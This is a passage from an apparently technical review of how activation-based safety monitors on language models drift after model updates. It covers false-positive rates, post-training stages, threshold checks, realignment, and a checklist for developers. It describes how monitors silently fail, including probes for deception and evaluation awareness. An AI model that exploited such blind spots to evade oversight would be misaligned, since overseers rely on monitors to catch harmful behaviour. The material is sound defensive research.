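In a service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, the Mistral monitor would raise 1,010 false alarms and catch 40 harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it would raise 15,120 false alarms and catch 79. A human reviewer would have to read about 190 harmless prompts for each harmful one, up from 25. If the monitor blocked prompts automatically, it would block about 14,000 more harmless prompts than before.

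The second Mistral update had the opposite effect. False alarms would fall from about 1,000 to about 55, but the monitor would also catch half as many harmful prompts. An operator could easily mistake the drop in false alarms for an improvement. This happened in only one of the 18 tests, so it's unclear how common such failures are.

The change in the average score doesn't always explain the new false-positive rate, because the spread of the scores also changes. A wider spread pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. If the average stays at 0 and the spread grows from 1 to 1.3, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.7%. Shire and Kim tested this on 63 combinations of update and layer. Estimates of the new false-positive rate from the new average and spread of harmless scores were within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for estimates from the average alone.

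Similarity scores do not show whether a monitor will survive an update. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, but the monitor's false-positive rate tripled. CKA and Procrustes distance use centred activations, so a shift that affects every prompt equally does not change them. Such a shift also leaves mutual k-NN unchanged when it uses ordinary distances.

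### Where in post-training the drift happens

Developers usually post-train a model with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on people's preferences between answers, and often reinforcement learning at the end. Most of the drift seems to come from the supervised step. For the open model OLMo 2 7B, Shire and Kim found that this step multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, while each of the next two steps changed it by about 5%. The comparison is imperfect because the base model received plain text and the later ones received text in a chat format.

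Two anonymous papers under review in October 2026 report much the same, according to Shire and Kim's summaries. *Fighting the drift* tests frozen probes throughout the post-training of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B and compares them with new probes trained at each step. Most of the gap between the frozen and new probes appears after supervised fine-tuning. *The base case* finds that in OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, rankings hold but the threshold that gives a 5% false-positive rate changes. This threshold changes less when an already post-trained model is updated than when a base model is.

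*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measures this more directly for a different kind of monitor, a probe for whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. In two sizes of OLMo, the probe's direction after supervised fine-tuning was within 4 degrees of its direction after each later step. The base model's direction was about 44 degrees away in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34 degrees away in the 32-billion-parameter one.

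It isn't settled whether developers should train a monitor on the base model or after supervised fine-tuning. *The base case* concludes that probes trained on the base model withstand later training best, but a developer might conclude that training after supervised fine-tuning is better.

Reinforcement learning on its own may change a model's activations very little. Tsatsos found that models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model had activations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the originals. For DeepSeek's reasoning models, which learned from example answers, the similarity was 0.79 to 0.96. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than those small public models received, so this result may not hold for current models.

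The effect of an update on a monitor also depends on the training data, and safety data can do more damage than general data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and, separately, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after the general data and 21 times after the safety data. The safety training appears to have moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. The shift was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, with a cosine of about 0.04, but it was large enough that even this small component mattered.

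### Checking and resetting the threshold

A developer can detect most of these failures without new labels if they kept the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. The simplest check is to run those prompts through the new model and count how many the monitor flags. Shire and Kim tested this on 156 combinations of update and layer, treating a rate as damaged if it had at least doubled or halved. The check identified 94% of the damaged cases and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified 2% of the damaged cases.

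They also tested an estimate that uses all the scores instead of only those near the threshold. Let μ and σ be the average and spread of the harmless scores, and T the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share above the threshold is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ).

The check computes this share twice, first with the old model's μ and σ and then with the new model's. It raises a warning if the second share is at least twice or at most half the first. It flagged 92% of the damaged cases and cleared 90% of the rest, about as well as counting did.

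Both checks need enough prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a threshold set to flag 1% of them, a developer expects ten alarms, but chance can move the number between about five and fifteen. At the stricter 0.1% that Anthropic used in its test on Claude Sonnet 4, the developer expects only one alarm, and would need about 100,000 stored prompts to expect 100. The estimate from the average and spread appears to need fewer prompts, but at such a low rate it depends heavily on whether the highest scores follow a bell curve.

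If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can score the same prompts with the new model and set a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In Shire and Kim's nine tests of this method, the false-positive rate on separate prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection doesn't always return to its old level. The Mistral monitor that had caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update caught 35% after the reset. In most of the other tests, detection was about as good as before or better.

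The reset works only for prompts from the same population as the stored ones. *The base case* found that the false-positive rate stayed wrong when the harmless prompts came from elsewhere. Averages can also hide a change for one kind of prompt. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the overall false-positive rate rose by only 17%, but the monitor flagged XSTest's harmless prompts more than twice as often. Tsatsos saw a similar problem on OR-Bench, where base-model probes at their default threshold flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 38–68% when used on DeepSeek's reasoning models.

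Instead of using stored prompts, a developer could adjust the monitor's threshold on live traffic to keep the flagged share constant, but this works only while the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5% in Shire and Kim's test, the method raised the threshold as if the extra attacks were drift. On one dataset, the monitor then caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts.

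Realigning the new model's activations does not remove the need to reset the threshold either. Shire and Kim fitted maps from the new model's activations to the old model's on harmless prompts and kept the old threshold. They tried a rotation (the Procrustes solution) and a general linear map with a penalty on large weights, each in three groups of nine updates. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the linear map and in 13 of 27 with the rotation, although AUROC stayed high throughout.

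This is consistent with Duan's results, which judged repairs by AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the prompts' scores, and a map can restore that order while changing the scores' average or spread. *Fighting the drift* also reports that realignment can level off below a newly trained probe, or even do worse than the frozen one. A developer who realigns therefore has to measure the false-positive rate again and usually reset the threshold. Anchored probes may need repair less often, since Bakker and Louizos found them more robust to quantisation and fine-tuning than ordinary probes, but they also need a threshold.

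### When is transfer needed at all?

When a monitor classifies requests, the old labels stay valid after an update, so a developer can usually train a new probe on the new model's activations instead of adapting the old one. New probes also tend to be more accurate. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a probe trained on the successor model did better than the transferred probe, by 0.006 to 0.033 AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes on OLMo 3 models to detect whether a statement is true. The probes made fewer errors on the post-trained models than on the base model, regardless of the number of labelled examples. An update can therefore make a property easier for a probe to detect, and a frozen probe may not benefit fully.

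Refitting becomes hard when the labels depend on the model's own behavior. To train a monitor for unsafe replies, a developer needs examples of them, and newer models produce few. At the rates of 1.0–4.8% that Bakker and Louizos saw on BeaverTails, collecting 500 unsafe replies takes about 10,000 to 50,000 prompts, and a safer model would require more.

Sometimes the developer can reuse the old model's labelled replies to train a monitor for the new model. Whether a reply contains instructions for making a bomb depends only on the text, so the developer can run the old replies through the new model and train on the resulting activations. But the new model might never write such text itself, so its activations while reading it could differ from those during a real failure. The method doesn't work for a monitor that predicts whether the new model will answer a question correctly, because the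 old model got different questions wrong.

Error monitors have a further problem. If their scores fall after an update, we can't tell from the scores alone whether they have drifted or the new model makes fewer mistakes. *Rankings survive, scales drift* (2026), another anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe, studies such monitors on models that process images and text, and proves that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can be right for every update. Harmless requests don't have this problem, because they are still harmless after the update.

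Transfer would save the most work for rare behaviour such as deliberate deception, but the shortage of real examples also makes a transferred monitor hard to test. Developers need real cases of deception to measure how many it misses, although they can measure false alarms on ordinary conversations. Even though transfer saves the examples needed for training, they still have to find or stage some for testing. Catching staged deception doesn't prove that a monitor, old or new, will catch the real kind.

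### What to check after an update

Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false-positive rate after every update, and Duan recommends a full retest after any fine-tuning and a spot check after quantisation. A developer with dozens of monitors can start with those most likely to fail. Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much AUROC a monitor would lose, using facts known before the update is tested, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. Retesting only the 30% of monitors with the largest predicted loss found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than choosing them by simpler methods. The predictor gave little advantage on a language model that it had not been trained on.

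Taken together, the results suggest these checks, in this order:

1. Compare the two models' width, layers, tokenizer and input format. If the width has changed or the developer has trained the new model from scratch, skip the old probe and go to step 5. If the chat format or default system prompt has changed, run all the tests in the new format.
2. Run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and count the alarms at the old threshold. Count ordinary prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous separately.
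3. Run the stored harmful examples through the new model. Measure AUROC and the share caught at the old threshold, with separate figures for each type of harm.
4. If AUROC has held but the false-positive rate has moved, reset the threshold on harmless prompts that resemble current traffic.
5. If AUROC has fallen, or the old probe can't run, train a new probe wherever the old labels still apply. Where they don't, collect new examples. Until there are enough, realign the old probe if the new model inherits the old weights, or use an anchored probe if it doesn't. Set a new threshold in every case.
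6. Test the repaired monitor on harmless and harmful examples that played no part in the repair. If there are no real harmful examples, record that its detection rate is unknown.
7. Test separately whether the new model still refuses harmful requests, because a working monitor is no evidence that it does.
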